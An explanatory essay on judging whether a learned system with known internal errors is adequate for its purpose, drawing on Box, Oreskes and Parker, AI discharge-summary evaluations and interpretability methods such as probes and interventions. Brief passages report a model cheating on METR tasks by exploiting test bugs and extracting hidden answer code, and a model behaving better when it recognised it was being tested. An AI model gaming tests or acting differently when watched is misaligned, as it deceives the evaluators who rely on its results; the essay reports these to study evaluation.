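# Judging whether a learned system with known internal errors is good enough for its task

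## What it means for a wrong model to be good enough

A learned system is a computer system that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Most learned systems today are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the outputs fit the examples well. Learned systems forecast the weather, sort medical scans and write text. They can do these tasks well even when their internal picture of the world is wrong in places, so someone who knows about the errors has to decide whether a system is good enough for a particular use. Nearly every model that scientists and engineers have relied on has had internal errors, so a known error is not enough reason to reject a system. A good test score is not enough reason to approve one either, because some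 systems that score well fail as soon as conditions change.

A learned system's internal model, which many papers call a world model, is whatever in the system represents the state and workings of its subject. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as a compact representation of an environment that lets one predict how the environment may change. *Business World Model* (2026) stresses that an AI agent can test scenarios in it before choosing what to do. People built such models by hand for AI's early planning programs. By 1990 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber was training neural networks to model an environment's dynamics from data. Control theorists had already argued that controlling a system well requires an internal model of it, though *Business World Model* points out that the model need not be an exact copy.

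*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) describes a hypothetical network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera turns the state of a real living room into an image, and the network turns the image into motor commands. The paper counts the network as using an internal model if its computation splits into two stages with the same end result. The first stage maps the image to a simplified state (the robot's place on a floor plan), and the second maps that state to the commands. Further conditions exclude cases where the "model" follows trivially from the data or the task. Whether large networks contain such a clean two-stage structure is in dispute, so an evaluator has to check each case.

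The floor plan omits nearly everything in the room, such as the colour of the sofa, but still determines how the robot moves. Omitting such details is hardly an error. The internal model is wrong where something it contains doesn't match the room, such as a wall half a metre out of position or a doorway that doesn't exist.

A metro map is deliberately wrong in this way. Designers of the London Underground diagram have drawn its lines as horizontals, verticals and 45-degree diagonals for over eighty years. According to Roberts and Rose's *Map-Induced Journey-Planning Biases* (2017), designers of such maps also expand the centre, compress the suburbs and shift things locally to make room for labels, which alters the distances between stations, the directions of lines and the relative positions of stations. The order of the stations and the connections are still right, so the map is good enough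 for a passenger working out which line to take and where to change, but not for a pedestrian deciding whether to walk from one station to the next.

The map's distortion affects passengers even underground. Guo's *Mind the Map* (2010) used data that London Underground collected from 1998 to 2005 to model how passengers choose between routes. It concluded that the map influenced their choices almost twice as much as actual travel time did, a a finding reproduced in the Second Avenue Sagas blog post *What impact a subway map's design* (2011). This doesn't show how much time passengers lost, so it doesn't show that the map is bad. But it suggests that the same map can be reliable for working out where to change trains and doubtful for finding the quickest route.

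### Useful, but never verified

Model pragmatism is the view that evaluators should judge a model by how well it serves a purpose, not by how closely it matches reality overall. Its best-known slogan, "All models are wrong but some are useful", is a section heading in the statistician George Box's *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building* (1979). His example was the ideal gas law, PV = RT, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. No real gas obeys the law exactly, but it is often a good approximation, and its form is informative because it comes from a physical picture of how gas molecules behave. Box thought there was no need to ask whether such a model is true, only whether it is "illuminating and useful".

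People tend to quote the slogan and stop there. Much of the paper is about a harder matter, namely which of a model's departures from the truth deserve worry. Suppose that a result f(β) depends on some feature β of the world, and that the model assumes the value β₀. The error that reaches the result is roughly

f(β) − f(β₀) ≈ (β − β₀) × f′(β₀),

the size of the discrepancy times the rate at which the result changes with β. Box called the rate the specific transmission. A large discrepancy does little harm where the transmission is close to zero, and a small one can do great harm where it is high.

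His statistical example makes the point better than the gas law does. Many standard tests assume that errors follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, but real errors often have heavier tails. This false assumption matters rather little for a test that compares the averages of several groups, but it can invalidate the result of Bartlett's test, which compares how widely the groups vary. The assumption is equally false in both tests, and only the purpose differs. How much to worry also depends on how often departures of a given size occur in practice and whether the sample is large enough to reveal them.

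Some statisticians reject the slogan. Mark van der Laan, in a magazine for the profession, called it "complete nonsense to state that all models are wrong" and objected to giving up on estimation from a true statistical model. In a 2015 letter to Amstat News, *In Response to ‘Statistics as a Science, Not an Art’*, a reader replied that for some problems all models are wrong and simple ones are useful anyway. The disagreement is probably narrower than it sounds. A statistical model can be true if it assumes very little, but a model specific enough to forecast a storm or steer a vacuum cleaner assumes a great deal and so is more likely to be wrong.

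Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) made a stronger claim than Box. In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, they argued that nobody can verify a model of a natural system. They were worried that officials and contractors were presenting computer models as "verified" or "validated" in work on the safety of a proposed nuclear-waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada. To verify a model is to show that it is true, which is possible only in a closed system, such as a proof in logic, where nothing from outside can interfere. A groundwater model is open because it needs to include how easily water passes through the rock at every point. Nobody has those measurements, and drilling enough holes to get them might change the rock.

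Agreement with observations does not prove that a model is true. Inferring that it is true because its predictions came true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Oreskes and colleagues give the example of someone who promises to stay home and work on a paper if it rains. Finding that person at home does not show that it is raining. Quite different models can produce the same output, and two errors in one model can cancel each other, often undetectably, so that a faulty model looks correct. Agreement does provide what they call confirmation, a degree of support that grows with the number and variety of successes.

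Past success was a poor guide to future accuracy in the cases Oreskes and colleagues cite. Five studies compared hydrological forecasts with what later happened, and none found that the model had predicted the future accurately. Typically, the modellers had misunderstood the system or failed to anticipate a change in conditions. Five is a small number of studies, but the models fit past data well. Oreskes and colleagues expected the same limits to hold for many AI models.

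Modellers did not agree on a response. Rykiel's *Testing ecological models* (1996) found that some authors considered validation essential and others considered it impossible. One difficulty is that the argument against verification applies, as its authors acknowledge, to every scientific hypothesis, so it does not help anyone tell a good groundwater model from a bad one.

### Adequacy for a purpose

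In *Model Evaluation*, the philosopher Wendy Parker (2020) argues that the hypothesis to test is that a model is adequate for some purpose. Trying to confirm the model itself, she argues, is usually a mistake. Taken as a hypothesis about how its subject works, a model is usually false, and its builders know this because they put in the simplifications and fictions themselves. Gathering evidence for a hypothesis known to be false makes little sense. It is also risky, because users who take one success as confirming the whole model may trust its other results, including those that the simplifications distort. The hypothesis that a model is adequate for a purpose can be true even when the model is false, and evidence can count for or against it.

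Parker defines adequacy in two ways, for a tool M and a purpose P:

- M is adequate for P in an instance of use I if and only if using M in I results in the achievement of P.
- M is adequate for P in a type of use C if and only if, in instances of that type, the achievement of P is very likely.

A model can meet the single-instance definition by luck. Suppose a climate scientist uses a model to find out whether greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950, and gets the correct answer. The model was adequate in that instance, even if the same procedure would often mislead her about other changes in the climate. To be adequate in a type of use, a model must be reliable. Parker also calls a type of use a context of use, and it covers who uses the system, by what method and in what circumstances. Parker's example is a model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level when a hurricane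 is near, which forecasters use to predict whether the water at certain places on the coast will pass hazardous levels within 48 hours. The model is adequate if they are very likely to get this right whenever they use it in their usual way and in their usual circumstances. Anyone who approves a system for repeated use needs this second kind of adequacy, so from here on "adequate for a purpose" means adequate in a type of use.

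The definition deliberately leaves open how likely "very likely" is, which can vary with the importance of the goal. Parker also takes no side on whether the probability is a long-run frequency or something else. Strictly speaking, the user rather than the tool achieves the purpose, but nobody has to use the model for it to be adequate, since the definition concerns what would happen in uses of that type. An evaluator can therefore ask whether a system is adequate before its release, or whether it would be adequate under a working method that its users hope to adopt later.

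Some purposes are all or nothing, such as identifying the source of a contaminant in a river. Others can be achieved to different degrees, and for these Parker adds the notion of fitness for purpose. If the purpose is to increase Illinois high-school students' knowledge of geography, the possible gains can be ranked from the least that would be acceptable to the most that anyone wants. A tool is fitter the higher the gain for which it is adequate, meaning that students using it almost always gain at least that much. Because fitness depends on what a tool almost always achieves rather than on its average result, a tool that usually does very well but sometimes does very badly may rank below a less impressive tool if the bad results are frequent enough.

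### The five things a model must suit

On Parker's account, a model must jointly suit its target, its user, the method of use, the circumstances and the goal. In the storm-surge case, the target is the sea along the coast, the users are forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, and the method is their forecasting procedure. The circumstances include working computers and a climate like today's, and the goal is to predict whether the water will pass the hazardous levels. A close match between the model and the sea meets only some of these requirements. Parker gives the examples of a physical teaching model so sensitive that vibration in the room disrupts it, and a set of accurate equations so complex that their users cannot pick out the explanation they need.

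Her most instructive case is a predictive computer model that contains an idealisation, or deliberate simplification. The model starts from an estimate of present conditions. The idealisation amplifies errors that are common in such estimates, which makes the predictions too inaccurate to use. With another method of estimating the starting conditions, the same model might be accurate enough.

For example, suppose that the idealisation triples any error in the starting temperature and that users can tolerate a final error of two degrees. If the method used to obtain the starting temperature is typically one degree out, the final error is three degrees and the model fails. The same model passes with a method that is half a degree out, because the final error is then one and a half degrees. As in Box's product, a discrepancy is multiplied, but here the discrepancy is in the data and the multiplier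 comes from the model. Users therefore need to know which method will supply the data before they can judge whether the idealisation is harmful.

The five requirements limit what an adequate model can be like but don't fully determine it. One model may predict well because its errors are all small, and another because its errors are large but mostly cancel. Oreskes and colleagues treated cancellation as a hidden fault, while Parker treats it as one legitimate way for a model to be adequate. The two positions are compatible, because cancellation may be dependable in one context of use and fail outside it. An evaluator who does not know that errors are cancelling cannot tell which changes of context would stop them from cancelling.

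Speed and transparency can also affect whether a model is good enough. Parker describes a Dutch study of a model for ranking water policies in the Rhine delta up to the end of the century. The researchers needed results accurate enough for floods and droughts, and a model fast enough to try numerous policies within a five-year programme. They also valued transparency because it would help them explore the options with the people concerned. A more detailed model that took months to run would have been worse for their purpose.

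### Blaming the model, and undervaluing accuracy

One objection is that this view faults a good model for its user's failings. Suppose a model represents its target very accurately, but its user feeds it poor data or cannot understand its output. By Parker's definitions the model is inadequate in that context, though the fault seems to lie elsewhere. Parker replies that this judgment covers only that context, and that the same model would no doubt be adequate in many others. Scientists often want such a judgment, since an imperfect method may be the best they can manage and they need to know whether the model will work with it. Judging the model inadequate also doesn't imply that they should change the model, since it may be easier to improve the data or train the user.

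These replies seem right, and for anyone approving a system they turn the objection into support for the view. If the doctors who will use a diagnostic system regularly misread its output, their patients don't benefit from how accurate it is when experts use it.

The other objection is that the view hides the value of accuracy, because it seems to treat ease of use as no less important than faithful representation of the target. According to this objection, practical limits such as slow computers are temporary, and accuracy is what will matter in the long run. Parker agrees that high-fidelity models are already desirable for many purposes, but denies that they are always the best tool. Some limits, such as those of human understanding, may well persist, and scientists have to choose models for the work they are doing now. Making a model more realistic also does not necessarily make it fitter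 for its purpose, as in the example of the equations that nobody could follow.

The objection is stronger here. In *Similarity, Adequacy, and Purpose*, a thesis built around models in astrophysics, Jacquart (2016) distinguishes a model's similarity to its target from its adequacy for answering questions, and argues that extending a model to new uses depends on the similarity. If that is correct, accuracy beyond what the current purpose needs matters little for a system with one fixed use, but a good deal for one whose owners will keep finding new uses. Parker can accept this by counting future uses among the system's purposes, but someone would then have to specify what those uses are.

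The philosopher Joel Katzav has also objected that evaluators often cannot tell whether a model is adequate, though choosing a more modest purpose can make this easier. A complaint in the notes to the 1994 paper is harder to answer. Workers on the Yucca Mountain project had proposed that a model need only be adequate for a given purpose, in their case compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues replied that this leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. A hydrologist had also suggested that when modellers cannot meet a standard of performance, they should change it to something more plausible yet still acceptable, and Oreskes and colleagues asked who decides what is acceptable. Parker's definitions do not answer these objections, because a model can be entirely adequate for a purpose that nobody should have, but they do make the purpose explicit so that others can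 dispute it.

### Simplifications that nobody chose

Philosophers developed this view with hand-built models in mind. Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, observe that its supporters had applied it almost exclusively to models that start from theoretical principles, such as Newtonian models of the pendulum or predator-prey models in ecology. The paper extends it to data and to processed versions of data, such as global temperature records. The definitions also apply to trained neural networks, since Parker framed them for tools in general, but a network's errors come from a different source, which changes what an evaluator can find out about them.

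Box wrote of "cunningly chosen" simple models. A physicist who treats a gas as ideal knows what she is ignoring and roughly when it will matter. A modeller may even leave out a process she knows to be real, to see how much it contributes. Modellers have reasons for these idealisations and usually record them. Nobody chooses the simplifications inside a trained network, however. Its builders choose the architecture, the data and the quantity that training minimises, and the fitting produces the internal model, accurate or not.

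Training corrects an internal error only to the extent that the error worsens the network's outputs on the training examples. Even a large error can remain if it doesn't worsen those outputs. Training therefore does fit the network to a purpose, but that purpose is scoring well on the training data. The user's purpose may be different, and the remaining errors may worsen the outputs on the user's cases.

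A good fit is also weaker evidence than it looks. Box warned that fitting tends to hide a model's faults, because it chooses the parameters that make the leftover errors look as much like random noise as possible, even when the model is wrong. Oreskes and colleagues used the phrase "forced empirical adequacy" for earth-science models that modellers keep adjusting to match new data. Both warnings were about models with far fewer parameters than a modern network, which gets nearly all of its content by fitting.

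Hand-built models differ from learned ones in degree, since they also contain mistakes that nobody intended, and their builders also tune them to data. But the evaluator of a hand-built model can learn a lot by reading how it works. Parker's example is a climate model with a "slab ocean", which includes no internal ocean dynamics. Anyone who learns this can rule the model out for studying how those dynamics will change, without running it. You can't read a similar list of assumptions from a network's weights, so its evaluator has to find the errors by experiment and base more of the verdict on tests, either on the intended uses or on similar ones.

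## Stating the purpose so that success can be checked

A test can count against a learned system only if the evaluator has decided beforehand what would count as failure. The purpose "summarise hospital discharge letters well" rules out almost nothing, because someone could defend nearly any readable summary as good in some respect. The evaluator has to turn it into Parker's kind of hypothesis, which is that the system is adequate for a purpose in a type of use, and make that hypothesis specific enough for a test to refute.

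Makers of medical software already have to state its purpose in a way that can be checked. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's regulator of medical devices, explains how in *Crafting an intended purpose* (2023). Its general rule is that a purpose is probably unsuitable if the manufacturer could not run a trial or gather evidence to show that the device performs as claimed.

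The guidance gives the example of a made-up product whose original purpose was "monitoring disease progression in patients with diabetes". In the rewritten version, trained optometrists use the software with named scanners to help identify stage 1 diabetic retinopathy, an early form of damage to the retina, in adults between 40 and 70 with confirmed type 2 diabetes. The software must detect at least 97 of every 100 people who have the condition (97% sensitivity) and clear at least 88 of every 100 who don't (88% specificity). The limits on age and type of diabetes match the training data, because the manufacturer had not shown that the software worked for anyone else. A trial could easily show that the software fails to meet this new purpose, which no trial could have done for the original.

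### The aim and the system's part in it

When a patient leaves hospital, the hospital writes to the general practitioner (GP) who takes over their care. England's patient-safety investigator, HSSIB, has examined the risks in passing on critical information at this point. A health service might therefore buy a system to summarise these letters, hoping to reduce readmissions.

That is a practical aim, and the summary is only one of many things that affect whether it is met. Parker observes that even when people use a model for a practical purpose, the model itself usually contributes knowledge. In the Rhine delta study, the ultimate goal was to protect the region from floods and secure its fresh water, but the model was used to predict roughly what each policy would do. Similarly, the summariser's role is to give the GP a short, correct account of the letter.

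Readmissions also depend on how ill the patients are and whether anyone acts on the letter. A mild winter or a flu epidemic could change the readmission rate however good or bad the summaries are. Checking the summaries themselves is quicker and shows the developers what to repair. But correct summaries are hardly worth paying for if they change nothing, so it is better to state two hypotheses, that the summaries are correct and that correct summaries reduce readmissions. Testing the second hypothesis requires a trial that compares patients whose GPs have the system with patients whose GPs don't.

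### Filling in the statement

**Target.** Suppose a hospital doctor types 50 mg in the letter when the patient takes 5 mg. A summary that repeats "50 mg" is correct about the letter and wrong about the patient. If the system receives only the letter, the letter is a reasonable target, provided that GPs know the summary will repeat the hospital's mistakes. The evaluator also has to decide which letters to include. If a manufacturer doesn't specify the patient population, MHRA assumes the largest one possible and expects evidence for all of it. A cautious first version might cover only adults leaving medical wards.

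The right measure of success depends partly on who the user is. A GP reading a discharge summary needs the new dose and the date of the next blood test, while a patient may need an explanation of what the drug is for. *LLM Discharge Summaries Improve Patient Activation* describes a randomised trial with patients as the readers. Researchers at a German hospital used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to produce patient-oriented versions of standard summaries. They measured patient activation, meaning the knowledge, skills and confidence that people need to manage their health after leaving hospital, which would be an odd measure for summaries meant for GPs.

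The users' skills matter too. In another of MHRA's illustrations, a manufacturer intends its gall-bladder software for GPs but has tested it only on ultrasound data from specialist radiographers at one centre. The manufacturer has to delay its application and investigate whether GPs can use the product.

**Method of use.** Stanford Medicine researchers ran a small pilot of a tool that drafts discharge summaries from patients' records, a task close to summarising letters. Missing information was the most common problem, according to epocrates, a medical information service. Many of the missing items were events that happened after the tool wrote its draft overnight, so the same software might have omitted less if the hospital had run it later in the day. In the letter example, the system therefore runs once, on the final letter, and the GP opens the full letter before changing a prescription.

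Human checks are also part of the method being judged. Fortune (2025) reported that a London patient was invited to diabetic screening because an AI-generated summary falsely described him as diabetic. The summary also contained a made-up hospital address. Health-service officials called the incident a one-off human error. They may be right about who was at fault, but if staff under normal pressure regularly let such errors through, the system is not adequate in that setting.

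The circumstances include the practice's normal workload, the formats in which the local hospitals send letters, and the software version. Fixing the version prevents what the MHRA calls function creep, in which updates add new functions until the evidence no longer matches the purpose.

In a statement of purpose, "well" takes the most work to define. NYU Langone, a New York health system, defined a good AI-drafted note as complete, concise, cohesive and free of confabulation (made-up content), according to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review. This definition names four separate qualities, but each still needs a definition that two graders would apply in the same way.

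*Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* defines two of these errors. An omission is the absence of important clinical information that was in the reference text and necessary for safe and effective care. A hallucination is added clinical information that the reference text neither contained nor implied. The researchers still did not estimate how common the errors were, because they found them difficult to label reliably. The statement should therefore specify who grades the summaries and what happens when graders disagree.

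Some errors are worse than others, so a purpose statement can add a stricter limit for the dangerous ones. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records that participants in a February 2026 discussion distinguished errors in summarising allergies from other summary errors. The document reports that discussion, not the regulator's policy.

**Frequency.** It matters whether the required rate applies to each item or to each letter. If a letter contains ten important items and the system gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that the whole summary is right is

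0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904,

so nearly one summary in ten contains an error. Scale matters as well, as the workshop's participants pointed out: a failure rate of 1% means a thousand faulty summaries in every hundred thousand letters.

An evaluator can compare a system with a fixed standard, with what people do now, or with another system. If the practice's staff already summarise 99% of letters correctly, a system that gets 98% right would make things worse. If staff get only 90% right, a system that gets 95% right would be an improvement even though it misses a 98% standard, and the practice may want to reconsider the standard.

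Filling every slot might turn the wish into the following statement. The figures are only examples, because the right ones depend on the consequences of errors.

| Slot | Choice |
|---|---|
| Target | The final discharge letter for an adult leaving a medical ward at either of two named hospitals |
| User | The GPs at one practice |
| Method of use | The system summarises each letter once, on arrival; the GP reads the summary and opens the letter before changing a prescription |
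| Circumstances | Normal working days, the hospitals' present letter formats, one fixed version of the software |
| Success | At most 150 words, with every diagnosis, change of medicine, allergy and follow-up task in the letter, and no clinical information that the letter does not contain or imply; two clinicians judge, and a third settles disagreements |
| Frequency | At least 98 letters in every 100 |
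| Comparison | No more failures than in the summaries that the practice's staff write now |

A test can now refute the claim. If the system failed on exactly 2% of letters, a random sample of 500 would contain about ten failures on average, and fewer than one such sample in a hundred would contain twenty or more. An evaluator who found twenty failures would have good reason to reject the claim.

### How the criterion can decide the verdict

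Two people can look at the same results and reach opposite verdicts because they define success differently. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which were which. They gave each summary up to five points each for completeness, correctness and conciseness. Both the physicians' and the system's summaries typically scored 14 out of 15, because the system's higher score for conciseness (5 against 4.5) offset its lower score for completeness (4.5 against 5). But the reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and only 85.3% of the system's. The system would therefore meet a hospital's requirement for an equal total score but not a requirement for equal trust.

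*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* found a similar split in a study of 100 hospital stays. Reviewers rated the physicians' and the model's summaries as comparable in quality and preferred them equally, but the model's were more likely to contain errors. The model's summaries also had a higher average score for potential harm, 0.84 against 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 7. Both scores are low, so the difference may not matter much to a hospital where doctors reliably correct the drafts.

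Whether Stanford's AI tool for hospital discharge summaries is good enough depends on what the hospital wanted it to do. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports that physicians felt significantly less burnt out, though the tool saved them only a modest amount of time. According to TechTarget, a technology news publisher, more than 65% of the clinicians believed the tool saved them time, and nearly a third thought it saved over 15 minutes per summary. The measured saving was about three minutes and was not statistically significant. The tool looks promising for reducing burnout but much less so for saving time. However, only ten physicians answered the survey, and two of them reported more burnout.

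A much larger difference appeared in June 2026, when METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would take to do it, and reports a 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task prohibited. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

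METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it left no data for several of the informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

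A company that wants software written within its rules would count an exploit as a failure. Someone studying whether a model can get round restrictions would record the exploit as an ability, but it wouldn't show that the model could do 270 hours of honest engineering. METR wanted to know whether the model could fully automate AI research. It concluded that the model could not, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

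### When nobody can tell whether the system is adequate

A precise hypothesis may still be impossible to check. Joel Katzav makes this objection to judging climate models by their adequacy, and restates it in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*. Suppose a climate model reproduces twentieth-century warming. To know how far this supports its predictions for the twenty-first century, scientists need to know how the model's errors affect those predictions. But their main tool for making quantitative judgements about the climate is the models they are trying to assess, so Katzav concludes that "we are stuck."

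Katzav's example is the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of ocean currents. Models from about 2010 simulated its collapse only when given about ten times as much fresh water as scientists thought had caused past collapses. Nobody had a well-supported estimate of how this error affected the models' predictions. Katzav therefore proposes that scientists assess whether a model's results are real possibilities, roughly outcomes that nobody has good reason to rule out.

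Dethier (2023), in *Against possibilist interpretations of climate models*, objects that simplifications alone don't make a model unreliable and that critics need specific reasons for distrust in each case. Katzav replies that scientists have no reliable way to work out what a model's successes and failures imply, and that he never argued from simplification alone. The Atlantic case supports Katzav because the error was large and its effect unknown, but it doesn't show that every prediction has this problem.

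Parker replies that Katzav's proposal fits her view, because revealing real possibilities is itself a purpose for which a model can be adequate. When evaluators cannot tell whether a model is adequate for one purpose, they can look for a related purpose that is easier to achieve and still worthwhile. For example, an engineer planning a flood barrier can use a list of water levels that might occur without knowing how likely each one is. Parker accepts that evaluators will sometimes remain unsure about every purpose they care about, but she attributes this to limited evidence, not to her view.

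The reply seems right, but an easier purpose needs to be stated as carefully as the original. A model that presented every conceivable outcome as possible would never miss one, but it would be useless. Evaluators may also choose the easier purpose because the system can meet it. Oreskes and colleagues had the same worry about modellers who relax their standards.

Katzav's circle doesn't arise for discharge letters, because a clinician can compare a summary with the letter itself. If the summaries turn out to be unreliable, the system may still be useful for an easier purpose, such as highlighting passages that probably require action while the GP still reads the whole letter. Highlighting can't introduce an invented diagnosis, but a GP who began to skip the unhighlighted parts would change the method of use.

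### How machine-learning research has tested its systems

Machine-learning researchers have often tested systems without stating a purpose in this much detail. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) examined 200 papers published between 2017 and 2021 at leading language-processing and computer-vision conferences. Of the 195 papers that evaluated a model, 175 used test data from the same distribution as the training data, and 53 used data from a different one (some did both). Only 31 reported whether differences were statistically significant, and 26 gave error bars or another measure of variation.

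Hutchinson and colleagues think that this kind of evaluation suits researchers who want to know which learning method is better. Someone choosing a system for an application wants to know how it will behave among the people and equipment around it. Accuracy on test data answers that question only under six assumptions:

- Only the consequences of using the system matter.
- The inputs and the correct answers capture everything relevant about the setting.
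- It makes no difference which inputs the errors fall on.
- A single number can sum up the effects on everyone.
- All errors are equally bad.
- The test data resemble the cases in use.

The paper identifies eight gaps that these assumptions leave. An evaluator who looks only at consequences, for instance, may overlook whether the developers obtained their data with consent. Hutchinson and colleagues imagine an app that helps blind people identify the groceries in their kitchens. Confusing two shapes of pasta is a small nuisance, but confusing two foods could be dangerous for someone with an allergy, and accuracy counts each as one error. A discharge summariser could likewise score well overall while making most of its errors on the letters of patients who take many medicines.

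The survey's papers predate the current use of language models in hospitals, and some newer medical studies are closer to actual use. The Dutch researchers tested a tool built into the hospital's record system, and NYU Langone plans a randomised trial that will measure the quality of notes and the time clinicians spend on them. But the Dutch researchers also note that most earlier evaluations involved drafts, small groups of patients or tools outside the record system. These examples all come from medicine, so they don't show how much machine-learning research in general has changed.

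Hospitals have sometimes adopted AI tools without waiting for better evidence. Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* reports that a London hospital trust has used such a tool since August 2025 and that a national rollout is planned. Two doctors' organisations have asked for more evidence that the tool is safe before it is used more widely.

### Common mistakes

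One mistake is to replace the purpose with a benchmark, a standard set of test cases for comparing systems. Researchers often score summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many of a reference summary's word sequences also appear in the system's summary. If the reference contains "no known allergy to penicillin" and the system drops the "no", nearly all the words still match, so the score barely changes. But the summary now suggests an allergy that the patient does not have.

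Evaluators also leave out the user. *Could AI improve discharge summaries*, by researchers at Imperial College London, reports promising results for AI-drafted summaries and says the next step is to learn whether GPs find them useful and easy to work with. The statement in the table has a similar weakness, because its graders judge the summary and not what the GP learns from it. The evaluator could correct this by asking GPs to read each summary and list what they have to do next, then checking their lists against the letter.

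The word "accurate" is unclear unless someone specifies which kinds of error count and how large an error is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) found high factual accuracy but more variable completeness, and longer summaries tended to be more complete without being more faithful to the source. A summary can therefore contain no false statements and still omit an important follow-up appointment. The acceptable error also differs between items. A GP may not mind if the summary gets the length of a hospital stay wrong by a day, but a summary that gives a dose as 50 mg instead of 5 mg fails, however good the rest is.

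## Finding where the system's internal model is wrong

Output tests can show that a learned system fails without showing why, and they miss any internal error that doesn't affect the cases tested. To find such errors in a neural network, evaluators read quantities from its internal activity, change that activity, or train the network on small new tasks and study its mistakes.

### Reading a quantity off the network

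A probe is a small model that predicts some quantity from a network's internal activity. Take the robot vacuum cleaner again. An evaluator puts the robot in several thousand known places and records, for each one, the list of numbers h that some layer of the network computes from the camera image. The evaluator then chooses weights w and a constant b so that

w · h + b ≈ the robot's distance from the wall,

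and checks the fit in places that played no part in choosing w and b. The network itself doesn't change. The usual score is R², the share of the variation in the true distances that the probe's predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always guesses the average scores 0.

Suppose the probe is accurate almost everywhere, but in one corner it reads three metres where the true distance is three and a half. The probe's readings alone can't show whether the network represents the wall in the wrong place or the probe fits badly in that corner.

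A probe's success is ambiguous too. The early layers still carry most of the camera image, so a probe could probably recover the colour of the sofa from them, even if the colour never affects the motors. A flexible enough probe can also compute the quantity from raw information that the network itself never combines. Many researchers therefore use linear probes like the one above, but these miss anything the network stores in a more complicated form.

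Vafa, Chang and colleagues point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) that when several descriptions of the world can be read from a network's activity, probing cannot show which one the network uses. The probe's score also depends on which description the evaluator chooses. In earlier research on networks trained on the board game Othello, probes gave different results depending on whether the researchers described the board in the standard way or inverted it according to whose turn it was. A low score may therefore mean only that the network represents the information in a different form from the one the evaluator tested.

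The philosophy paper *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) proposes three criteria for deciding whether a component of a language-processing network represents a property, and shows how to test for them with probes.

### Changing the activity and watching the output

An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. The evaluator shifts the activity h in the direction w until the probe reads half a metre less, changes nothing else, and watches the motors. If the robot now turns half a metre early, the network was probably using that quantity to steer. A related method, activation patching, copies activity from a run on one image into a run on another and checks whether the output changes to match.

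Interventions can also help locate the fault in the doubtful corner. If the evaluator raises the reading there from three metres to three and a half and the robot no longer turns too early, the fault was probably in the network, not the probe.

Causal abstraction turns this kind of test into a definition of what it means for a network to carry out a computation. Roughly, a network carries out a simple computation if each change to a variable in the description of that computation corresponds to some change in the network's activity that leads to the same result. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use the theory in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* to explain what it takes for a system to implement a computation over representations. An evaluator could use the theory to check whether the vacuum cleaner's network really computes a floor plan from the image and then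 computes motor commands from the floor plan.

If an intervention has no effect, the network may still use the quantity, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere. If the intervention has a large effect, the evaluator may have pushed the network into a state that no real image would produce. It is useful to compare the result with a change of the same size in a random direction. If that change also makes the network misbehave, the original effect is only weak evidence that the network uses information about walls.

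Interventions have already changed how people interpret a test result. Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in one set of tests, but its developers suspected it had recognised that it was being tested. When they subtracted the activity pattern associated with that recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

### Checking what the network learns from a few examples

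Vafa and colleagues look for faults without opening the network at all. Any method that learns from limited data has to extrapolate to cases it hasn't seen, and its inductive bias is its tendency to extrapolate in some ways and not others. A network that has learned how some world works should extrapolate in ways that fit that world. The inductive bias probe tests whether it does. (Despite the name, it is not a probe in the sense above, because nobody reads anything off the internal activity.)

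The simplest world in the study is a line of up to five positions. A sequence of moves (left, right or stay) starts at position 1, and the state is wherever the sequence ends. "Right, right, left" and "stay, right" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. Once a network has learned to continue such sequences, the test goes like this:

1. Give each position a label, 0 or 1, at random.
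2. Take 100 sequences, give each one the label of its final position, and train a copy of the network on them.
3. Have the copy label sequences that were not among the 100.
4. Repeat with new random labels until there are 100 differently trained copies.
5. Compare the labels that each copy gives to pairs of sequences.

The labels are arbitrary, so accuracy isn't the point. What matters is whether a copy gives the same label to sequences that end in the same place. Write φ(x) for the state that sequence x leads to, and m̂_D(x) for the label it gets from the copy trained on dataset D. Let 1(y, y′) equal 1 when two labels are the same and 0 when they differ. The inductive bias towards respecting state is

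R-IB = E[ 1(m̂_D(X_i), m̂_D(X_j)) | φ(X_i) = φ(X_j) ],

which is how often, on average over datasets and pairs, two sequences in the same state get the same label. The inductive bias towards distinguishing state is

D-IB = 1 − E[ 1(m̂_D(X_i), m̂_D(X_j)) | φ(X_i) ≠ φ(X_j) ],

which is one minus how often two sequences in different states get the same label.

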